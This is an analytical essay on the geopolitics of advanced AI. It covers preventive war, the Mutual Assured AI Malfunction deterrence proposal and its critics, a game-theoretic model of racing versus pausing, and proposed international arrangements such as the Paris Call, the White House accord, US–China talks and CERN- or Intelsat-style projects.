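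A leading bloc that wants to avoid an attack can try to make the shift in power smaller, for example by letting the follower buy or copy its technology. The spread of technology that keeps one bloc from outgrowing the other should therefore also make a preventive attack less tempting, while very effective chip controls could make one more tempting. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might let countries make binding commitments, which would be a more direct remedy. Nobody has yet shown how a government could use AI to bind itself.

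Some people describe superintelligence, AI that is far better than humans at nearly everything, as a prize that two states can't share. Powell argues that an indivisible prize is not a separate cause of war. Two evenly matched states could toss a coin for it and have the same chances of winning as in a war, without the destruction. They may not do so because the loser could refuse to accept the result, which is again a commitment problem.

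Repeated dealings gave Birch a reason to obey the court, but they don't help if one side may not survive the first round. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can retaliate after being killed. Their problem comes from the advantage of striking first, whereas Birch's comes from its own decline. AI could create both problems at once. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state builds superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

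### What nuclear weapons do to the costs

A shift in power can at most take a side from certain victory to certain defeat, so it can't justify an attack if the two sides' combined losses from war would exceed the value of what is at stake. Two states with secure nuclear arsenals are in this position in most disputes. If each would lose three times the value of the stakes in a nuclear war, their combined losses would be six times that value, and neither would have reason to attack over any shift in power.

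But these losses from war are measured relative to the stakes. If the loser would be permanently at the winner's mercy, the stakes might be 30 times as large, and each side's losses from the same war would be only 0.1 of what is at stake, the level at which Birch attacked.

Advanced AI could also weaken the arsenals. According to Rendall and colleagues, some analysts worry that it could find a rival's submarines and mobile launchers or run a missile defence that stops every missile. Fearon doubts this, because he expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Even if he is right, a state that believed its deterrent would stop working next year would have a reason to threaten war this year, while the threat was still effective.

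Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless activity, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government would be most likely to take a similar gamble if a rival's leading AI systems were clearly in an intelligence explosion. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the United States and China already disagree about its status.

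Declining powers may not attack every time they stand to gain from it. For example, the United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly.

A state also has options short of war. Suppose that a follower would lose 0.3 by falling behind and 3 in a nuclear war, and that disrupting the leader's AI project would keep it from falling behind. Leaving aside the cost of the operation itself, disruption is worthwhile if it has less than a 10 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war. If disruption works only half the time, that chance has to be below 5 per cent. Limited sabotage is therefore far more tempting than war, and each side can expect the other to consider it.

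### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes making this threat the basis of a stable arrangement. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each state deters the others from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that might achieve it.

The centre's AI Safety Newsletter argues that a state that builds superintelligence can undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, and endangers everyone if it loses control. The rivals have a reason to stop the project in both cases, and knowing this may be enough to deter the state from starting. In terms of the commitment problem, sabotage keeps p′ from falling below p, so the follower does not need a war to protect itself.

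The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, under which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM is already the default, since large AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect. Their wider plan, the Multipolar Strategy, also includes keeping AI chips away from terrorists and strengthening each country's own economy. They reject an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they expect China would attack it rather than wait for the result.

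For MAIM to keep the peace, each state must see enough of its rival's work to distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial AI, and must be able to disrupt such a bid before it succeeds. Both sides must also know roughly what would provoke an attack, and any attack must stay limited.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest measures for each of these. Their clearest example of a provocation is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large population of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers. They want states to agree on an escalation ladder that starts with spying and reaches military force only after milder steps have failed. They also want states to build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and to let rivals inspect them to some degree.

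Under the plan, states should also avoid protecting their AI projects too well. There is a precedent in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences because a side that could block the other's missiles might attack without fear of retaliation. Similarly, a state that made its data centres safe from attack would alarm its rival, even if its reasons were purely defensive.

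### Would the threat deter anyone?

The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND noticed a gap in this reasoning. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI project, while a state that ignores it loses the project only if the sabotage works, so it has little reason to stop. Suppose a project costs 1 and superintelligence would be worth 20. A rival would then have to disrupt at least 19 out of 20 projects before starting one was not worth its cost.

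Sabotage may not be very reliable. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that it would usually only delay an AI project. In exercises he took part in, people playing the American and Chinese governments commonly sabotaged each other, but both sides kept making progress, more slowly. To deter a determined rival, a state would probably have to threaten things other than AI projects, which makes a wider war more likely.

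In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to several critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that MAIM is useful even if it fails to stop a rival's project. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it might choose slower, safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it refused all inspection and kept hardening its sites, everyone would at least know its intentions.

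This reply is reasonable, but it is also a large concession. An arrangement that only slows both sides reduces the yearly shift in power, which helps under Powell's condition, but it doesn't prevent the shift. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the standoff needs to last only some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

Visibility may be the weakest of the conditions. Jason Ross Arnold's commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that chips and data centres are the easiest things to count but do not reliably show how far a project has got. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less computing power than they expected. A state could mistake preparations for a national cloud service for a bid for dominance, or overlook a better algorithm that needs no new buildings.

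Even a good spy agency would raise many false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 100 large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and the agency classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It raises the alarm over 9 of the 10 real bids and 9 of the 90 harmless projects, so half of its alarms are false. If a state attacked after every alarm, half of its attacks would hit harmless projects.

A spy who can see how far a rival's work has got can often steal it too, as Arnold notes, and the rival may not believe that the spy came only to look. Inspection would be less provocative, but it has a problem that MIRI's essay calls circular. States need a credible threat to make rivals accept inspectors, but without inspectors they cannot tell when to carry out the threat.

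It is also hard to set a threshold for attacking a rival, because AI takes over research gradually and a state could approach an intelligence recursion in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. The essay also argues that the gap between permitted automation and a decisive advantage is too short for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give rivals months or years. They add that a threat can deter without an exact threshold, since nobody knows how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out.

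A vague threat can work against an act that everyone would recognise, such as an attack that blacks out a country. But not everyone would recognise the handover of research to AI, which has already begun. According to METR, Anthropic is some way into this process, with no obvious threshold ahead.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. They argue that retaliation would be less reliable than with missiles, and that a victim of sabotage might not know whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM depends on prevention, not retaliation, so a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. They instead compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons. This fits MAIM's logic better, but China, unlike Iran, could respond with nuclear weapons.

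Many of the critics' worries would exist without MAIM. Poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race dangerous, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, and a state that feared for its survival might use sabotage even without a written strategy. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that both racing and deterrence raise the risk of escalation. But they expect deterrence to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep lowering the cost of a dangerous project. Deterrence also works only if leaders on both sides already believe in it, and there may always be some who haven't heard of it. They add that a long standoff could make AI itself more dangerous, since each state would want systems that strongly favour it and police its rivals.

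Nozick's rules would permit some of this sabotage and forbid the rest. Ash may not suppress Birch for what it might do later, so fear of what China or the United States might do with superintelligence would not justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, and say that seeking total dominance can itself be an act of war. The danger of losing control fits Nozick's theory more easily, because he let people stop risky procedures if they compensated the people they stopped.

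### Giving more states the power to stop a project

MAIM mostly concerns the United States and China, which leaves France, Britain and every other country depending on how well those two watch each other. A later proposal would extend MAIM to several sovereign powers. Members would put most of the world's advanced computing power in a few closely watched sites supervised by an international organisation, and each member would keep some means of halting dangerous work there.

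The organisation could cut off a state that broke the rules. Separately, a group of members could switch off computing equipment remotely without the organisation's consent. The proposal suggests a threshold of around 30 per cent, or 6 of 20 members. As a last resort, states with strong enough forces could attack the sites, which would be far from any city. The members could therefore still act if someone captured the organisation or a great power blocked its decisions.

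Shared sites and agreed rules for halting projects address two of the objections to MAIM. Watching a few shared sites is easier than spying on dozens of companies, and a state that halts a project under agreed rules is less likely to start a war. A low threshold also makes it hard for a large bloc to shield its own project.

The same voting threshold lets a minority threaten to stop safe work unless others make concessions. The last resort, an attack by a single state, is more worrying because it does not require a vote. Suppose each state that can attack alone has an independent 2 per cent chance a year of doing so by mistake. The chance of at least one mistaken attack is then about 4 per cent a year with two such states and 18 per cent with ten. Cooperation should make each state less likely to make a mistake, but it would have to reduce that chance a lot to offset the larger number of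 states.

The proposal also can't work until states join, and it would pressure reluctant ones by announcing in advance which developments would justify intervention. Until most of the leading states join, it is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with more participants. A country such as Russia, with a weak AI industry and a large nuclear arsenal, could use the same reasoning to justify its own threats.

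### A game of racing and pausing

A government might also hold back without being threatened, because it considers racing too dangerous. Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence usually say that each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this claim with a game in which two states each choose once whether to race or pause.

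In this game, a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which would be a catastrophe for both states. A state that pauses keeps developing AI, but more slowly, and takes every precaution, so it runs no such risk. If both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely.

The game has four other quantities:

- Δ is the leader's lead in capability, with 0 meaning that the states are level.
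- W is the winner's advantage. If it is 1, the loser gets nothing, and if it is 0, the loser does as well as the winner.
- C is the cost of losing control, where winning safely is worth 1. It can be much larger than 1.
- σ is uncertainty about the technology. In the formulas it works like luck, so that a high σ resembles low decisiveness in Hirshleifer's contests.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing while its rival pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). When σ is 0.1, this factor is about 4.5, which raises an even chance to 82 per cent.

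The payoffs below follow from their formulas for two level states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

The critics are right when C is below about 1.6, because each state then gains by racing whatever the other does. When C is 1, for example, both end up with 0.28 instead of 0.50. When C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, neither wants to race if the other pauses, but each would still race if it expected the other to. Above about 8.9, racing is worse even against a rival that races, because a second reckless project makes a catastrophe more likely.

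Roussel and colleagues call these three worlds Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. In a fourth, Subversion, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the follower races because it sees a small chance to overtake. The next table gives the values of C that produce each world as the lead grows, again with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Lead (Δ) | Leader's chance if both choose the same | Preemption: both race | Trust: both race or both pause | Subversion: only the follower races | Safe Harmony: both pause |
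|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 95% | never | never | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

Roussel and colleagues conclude that states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. A level state that races alone raises its chance of winning by 32 percentage points, whereas a leader with a 95 per cent chance gains fewer than 4, which is hardly worth a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under their formulas, a small lead can be worse than none, because the follower has even more to gain from racing than a level rival would. With a lead of 0.1, C must reach 2.8 before a mutual pause is stable.

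It is hard to say which row describes the United States and China. Their best models are only months apart, which suggests the top of the table, but American companies have far more computing power, which suggests the bottom. If the bottom of the table is more accurate, the Americans could have good reason to pause while China races.

A mutual pause is easier to sustain when second place is more tolerable. With W at 0.7 and the states evenly matched, the pause is stable from a C of 0.8 instead of 1.6. Giving luck a larger role by doubling σ to 0.2 also lowers the threshold to 0.8, because a state that is unsure whether racing would bring victory has less reason to accept the danger.

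The result most favourable to a pause depends on what governments believe about C. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried. They cite letters from leading researchers, an American poll in which 61 per cent said that AI poses risks to humanity, the 2023 Bletchley summit in Britain, and the safety institutes that followed. This shows that concern spread quickly in Western countries, but it is weak evidence of what the people who would decide believe. Most of the government measures date from 2023 and 2024. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned, that is, whether it would pursue the goals its makers intended.

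In the game, both states also choose only once, with the same view of C, and the game ends when someone wins. In practice, a government could pause, watch its rival and change its mind. That probably makes Trust easier to reach, provided each side can check what the other is doing.

### Adding the danger of war

Rendall and colleagues consider three dangers of an AI race: that a rival gets ahead, that the race leads to war, and that humans lose control of AI. The moratorium game includes all of these except war.

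The danger of war strengthens the case for a pause. If any race carries a 1 per cent chance of a war that would reduce each state's payoff by 10, the expected loss is 0.1. When C is 1, this lowers the value of racing against a pausing rival from 0.57 to 0.47, which is less than the 0.50 from a mutual pause. Evenly matched states that had to race can now both pause, although each would still race if it expected the other to.

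The threat of sabotage under MAIM lowers the value of racing in the same way, even if it stops fewer than 19 projects out of 20. The two approaches are therefore closer than their supporters suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and nobody could check compliance. But if fear of losing control already brings both sides close to pausing, a moderate threat might be enough to make them pause. However, the threat itself can cause the war that both sides want to avoid.

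Rendall and colleagues see more hope in joint research on safety, which could succeed even if attempts to restrict AI fail. In the moratorium game, if such research cut the risk from racing from 15 to 5 per cent without slowing the race, C would have to be about 6.8 before evenly matched states could sustain a pause. The states would therefore race in more cases, but each race would be less likely to end in disaster. This seems worth it if they were going to race anyway.

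### How far the nuclear comparison goes

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The scholars agree that AI differs from nuclear technology in some large ways, since it has uses throughout the economy, private companies build most of it, and software is much harder to detect than uranium. Most therefore avoid calling the whole AI competition an arms race, though they accept the term for military AI.

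Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons is useful even where the two technologies differ. Nuclear strategists developed concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that can describe other rivalries, and their failures show what to avoid. Stafford and colleagues, whose work is included in the review, combine an arms race with a patent race. They find that spending on safety can increase the total risk by encouraging states to deploy AI earlier, and that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. Both findings resemble what happens in the moratorium game.

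MAIM borrows the language of mutual assured destruction, but it is supposed to stop states from acquiring a capability, whereas nuclear deterrence stopped them from using weapons they already had. Nuclear deterrence has a poorer record of preventing acquisition. The Soviet Union, China and several other countries built nuclear weapons despite strong opposition from their rivals.

Early attempts to share control of nuclear technology are a closer parallel to the commitment problem. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, states would have handed dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. As a rising state, it had no reason to accept terms that would keep it behind, and the United States could not easily prove it would give up its lead.

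The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did better. Hatz describes a study in which Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading further. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would be. The powers have not done so yet, and the balance may change faster than they can reach agreement.

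## Could AI developers or governments form a federation?

To share a court, Ash and Birch only had to agree on what to do when their verdicts differed, not on how strong each of them should be. AI developers and governments might be able to reach a similar agreement. In the autumn of 2026 they announced several agreements on testing, incident reports and the military use of AI, but none created a body that can overrule a member.

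### What a federation of AI powers would need

The protective agencies suggest five requirements:

1. Members can harm one another or outsiders, so each gains something from limits on the rest.
2. Some body decides the cases on which members disagree.
3. Rules settle which cases go to that body and which each member decides alone.
4. Every member can check the facts that matter, such as whether another member has broken a rule.
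5. Defying a decision costs a member more than it gains, which is the compliance condition that Birch faced over the barn.

AI developers easily meet the first condition. If one of them publishes a model that is good at breaking into computers, its rivals' computers are at risk along with everyone else's. The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that it considers safe, but a rival's tests suggest that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. There are now two verdicts on the same facts, as there were about the barn. Unless a government steps in, the developer decides because it owns the model.

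Unlike Nozick's agencies, AI companies are also already governed by states. If Google breaks a contract with Anthropic, Anthropic can sue, so the two companies don't need a private court for ordinary disputes. A state could even supply the guards that the court of Ash and Birch lacks. If American developers contracted to accept an arbitrator's rulings on safety, an American court could enforce those rulings.

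But a state can also forbid such a contract. No court has authority that both OpenAI and DeepSeek would accept, so an American and a Chinese developer are much closer to the position of Ash and Birch than two American developers are.

### What developers already share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum, a non-profit industry body, publishes safety research and recommended practices. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. This agreement helps meet the fourth requirement, but the Forum is closer to a trade association than to a court. It has no procedure for stopping a member from releasing a model that the others consider dangerous.

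Getting developers to share information about incidents is hard, because the one that reports an incident usually suffers for it. Suppose a developer that reports an incident loses 2 units through lost business and legal trouble, and one in ten concealed incidents is discovered. The developer is better off reporting only if it would lose more than 20 units when a concealed incident is discovered. A voluntary forum can't impose a penalty that large. Developers will probably still share warnings about outside attackers, since being attacked by a criminal who also targets everyone else doesn't make a developer look bad.

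Two developers showed more restraint than this calculation might suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on December 5, 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). Both companies told the US government, consulted it about what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also plan to move their own systems to newer standards, which do not share the weaknesses, by mid-2027 instead of several years from now.

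Each company could have made the other's restraint pointless by publishing, so the first requirement was clearly met, but the statement mentions no shared body that made decisions. The companies had a government to consult, and without one they would have needed another way to settle any disagreement about disclosure. They also acknowledged that American labs are not the only ones doing this research. A pact between two developers can give defenders more time, but a third developer could still make the same discovery.

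American developers made broader promises at the White House on September 29, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Under its main steps, each company is to set up internal controls, work with an independent outside auditor, and have a committee of its board read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

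Under these steps each company polices itself, although Donald Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Google gets no right to inspect OpenAI, and if OpenAI's auditor finds a serious fault, OpenAI's own board decides what to do. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the arrangement. It could become something like a court if it had the power to give orders, but Trump called the accord only "morally binding".

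CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "almost like a constitution". That overstates the comparison, because the accord doesn't set out who decides what, as a constitution does. The accord leaves room for Congress to turn its steps into law, which would give the auditors' findings more weight.

### When is a safety agreement a cartel?

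An agreement among AI developers to slow down could violate American antitrust law, because it looks a lot like an agreement between competitors to sell less. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that break it can face criminal charges, and their customers can sue for three times their losses.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Developers who agreed to delay their models because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. An agreement on how to test models is probably safer legally, because courts often accept that common standards help customers.

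Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought safety work did not have to wait for one. On September 18, 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

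Public statements seem a weak basis for such a claim. In a 2007 case about local telephone companies, the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just that competitors behaved alike. But even a weak suit can discourage cooperation. It could, for example, give a lawyer at Google a reason to advise against a call with OpenAI about a dangerous capability.

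In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of those who answered opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, which would list the kinds of talks between companies that the government does not intend to challenge. The Justice Department already lets companies ask in advance whether it would object to a plan.

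There is a good argument for giving AI developers antitrust guidance but not an exemption. Cowen feared that agencies which cooperate to punish outlaws could also cooperate to shut out honest newcomers, and AI developers could do this through safety standards. OpenAI could easily afford a testing requirement that costs $50 million, but most start-ups could not. An exemption would make it harder to challenge a standard written to exclude them.

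However, guidance binds only the regulators who issue it, so the subscribers could still sue. An exemption passed by Congress could prevent those lawsuits. Developers can probably exchange incident reports under guidance alone, but a joint pause would be risky without a new law.

A government could also order every developer to pause. This would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. It would also remove most of the need for a federation of developers, at least inside one country. American developers are already subject to the kind of antitrust regulation that Hanson proposed for private law, which makes both cartels and federations harder to form.

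### The Paris Call

Governments don't have to worry about antitrust law when they deal with one another. On November 9, 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as the first signatories. The declaration was open to new endorsements, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom have joined Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the Japanese company Sakana AI is no longer listed.

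Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord. The two companies have therefore made promises to a group of governments that does not include their own, and those governments have little power over them except by controlling access to their own markets.

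The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models and agree to publish their non-sensitive results in a standard format. This would help with the fourth requirement, since a French laboratory and a Canadian one could compare results directly. Developers also commit to having a way to shut down the models they control, even during training. They will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives them wide discretion to decline it.

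The signatories recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely warnings, but they go no further than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The second published version of the declaration adds "verification" to the areas where results are urgent, but it does not assign anyone to do the verifying.

Signatories to the declaration commit to complying with standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Suppose an American authority approves a model and a French one rejects it. The developer could comply with both by keeping the model out of France. That would be enough if the danger also stayed out of France. But if the danger is that someone in Texas will use the model to attack a French hospital, the French authority needs a say over what the developer sells in Texas. The declaration gives no way to settle this,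 which is the same problem Ash and Birch had with the lame horse.

The French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared risk limits. The missing limits are probably the more basic problem, because without them even a court with its own police would have no rule to enforce. One such limit might be a ban on releasing any model that can plan a biological attack.

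### The proposal from the United Nations

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wants an agreement with wider membership. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on November 23, 2026, he urged countries to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks and to set up independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses.

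He told the Security Council the next day that countries should agree on common baselines for advanced AI and common methods for evaluating and verifying risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wants to build on two existing UN bodies, a dialogue in which every country has a voice and a scientific panel that gives all countries the same evidence. The panel could matter a lot for a federation, because members that dispute the facts will also dispute any ruling based on them. A country is more likely to believe a panel that includes its own scientists than a report from its rival.

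But a shared account of the facts would not make anyone comply. The Security Council can impose binding measures on states, but the United States and China are among the five members that can veto them. A UN framework could therefore bind most countries but would still depend on the consent of the two with the strongest AI.

Participants at the Barbados meeting also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, which is less of a concern for rich countries. A country with no chips has little to offer a federation and loses little by staying out. Shared chips would give it a reason to join, and the threat of losing access could modestly discourage members from breaking the rules, though only those that need the chips.

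### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi Jinping made a narrower start in Washington in September 2026. They agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree* that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating.

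*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of the talks. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, because Trump dislikes the term AI, while China's State Council calls them an AI dialogue. The wording makes no practical difference for an exchange of views, but it would matter in a treaty, which has to define the systems it covers.

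In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the talks to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge. Trump had seemed less keen in September, when he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

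EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. The nearest precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which had no power to decide anything but let leaders explain themselves quickly. A similar line could help if, for example, a Chinese company's AI agent accidentally broke into an American power station and the American government had an hour to decide whether the country was under attack.

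A government that sends an alert admits that something went wrong and may reveal what its AI can do. The government that receives the alert has to decide whether to believe it, since a state planning an attack could send the same message as a state that has had an accident. The channel therefore works best between governments that have another way to check whether an alert is true.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports two versions of what they agreed, both from Bessent. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no major military operation should start without a human. Only the first version would clearly cover a drone that picks its own target. Either version would extend Joe Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement that humans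 should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Bessent insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with competition. The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules to cover data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The four arrangements can be set against the requirements that are hardest to meet:

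| | Who decides a dispute? | What can members check? | What does defiance cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Nobody | What other members choose to share | Reputation |
| White House accord | Each company's own board | Little, unless companies publish their audits | Reputation, and perhaps stricter laws later |
| Paris Call | National authorities, with no rule for conflicts between them | Published test results | Reputation, unless a national law applies |
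| US–China channel | Nobody | What the other government reports | Worse relations |

All four could still be useful, because governments that already exchange warnings and test results would find it easier to set up a court after a bad scare. But all four are weak at dealing with defiance, and more signatures on the same texts would do little to fix that.

### A CERN for AI

Under other proposals, countries would build advanced AI together. They would not need a court to decide whether one another's models were safe, because they would share the same models.

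One model for such a federation is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954. Each member state has one vote in CERN's council, and *AI relevant regulation CERN* notes that the council must approve new members unanimously. Under CERN's founding convention, disputes between members about its meaning go to the International Court of Justice unless those members agree on another way to settle them.

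*Building CERN for AI*, a paper from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, sets out a version for AI. The first members would be countries in the European Union and the European Economic Area, along with trusted research partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. These members would keep ultimate control. Two independent expert boards would advise them, one on whether the work still served the project's mission and the other on scaling up and deploying the AI. Other countries could join later at lower tiers, with less access to sensitive technology.

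CFG suggests setting up the project as a Joint Undertaking, a kind of body the European Union already uses for large research programmes. The project would then have an existing court, since the EU's Court of Justice can hear at least some disputes involving such a body. EU members are used to obeying that court. Canada and Switzerland are not subject to it in the same way, so they would have to accept its authority by a separate agreement or insist on arbitration.

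The computing power would be housed on at most five campuses with fast connections between them. CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that the project would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips. Each superchip contains two processors, and each processor does roughly two and a half times the work of an H100, so the total is about a million H100-equivalents. That is slightly less than SpaceX already has at Colossus 2. By the time Europe had bought and installed the chips, several American companies would probably have more.

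A CERN for AI would therefore be unlikely to dominate anyone. Companies in its member countries, such as Mistral, could also keep competing with it. It would resemble a federation in one way, because countries that could act alone would submit to common decisions. But it would mostly be one more strong developer, owned by several governments, with no authority over others such as OpenAI or DeepSeek.

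### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and a co-author, proposes a commercial precedent for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI). Intelsat was an international organisation, founded in 1964 under American leadership, that owned and ran the first global system of communications satellites. The paper argues that AGI, like satellites, is likely to have mainly commercial uses, so Intelsat is a closer parallel than CERN, which does pure science, or the Manhattan Project, which built a weapon.

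Intelsat's members voted in proportion to their shares, which were based on their investment and, later, on their use of the system. The American member, the company Comsat, started with 61 per cent of the vote but could not pass important decisions alone, because these also needed support from other members with at least 12.5 per cent. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40 per cent and sent legal disputes to arbitration.

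Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* adapts this plan to AI. A small group of democratic countries would found the project, and votes would again follow shares, with the United States holding 52 per cent. Members would ban the training of the most advanced models outside the project. The project would have strong security, and no single country would control all of its computing power or all copies of its models' weights. The purpose is to give the project a temporary monopoly, so that it can slow down if necessary without losing to a rival.

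How much power a 52 per cent share gives the United States depends on the voting rule. If a simple majority decides, the United States can pass anything alone. If a decision needs two thirds, it can still block anything, but it needs almost 15 percentage points from its partners to pass something. A two-thirds rule would be closer to how Intelsat worked in its first years.

A vote also matters less than the ability to carry it out. Suppose the project encrypts its models' weights and splits the key among five members, so that any three can unlock the weights together. The United States could then win every vote and still be unable to run the model alone. But if most of the chips are in Texas and the model is already running there, American soldiers could seize the data centre while the weights are unlocked. Dividing the key therefore protects the partners only if the computers are divided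 too.

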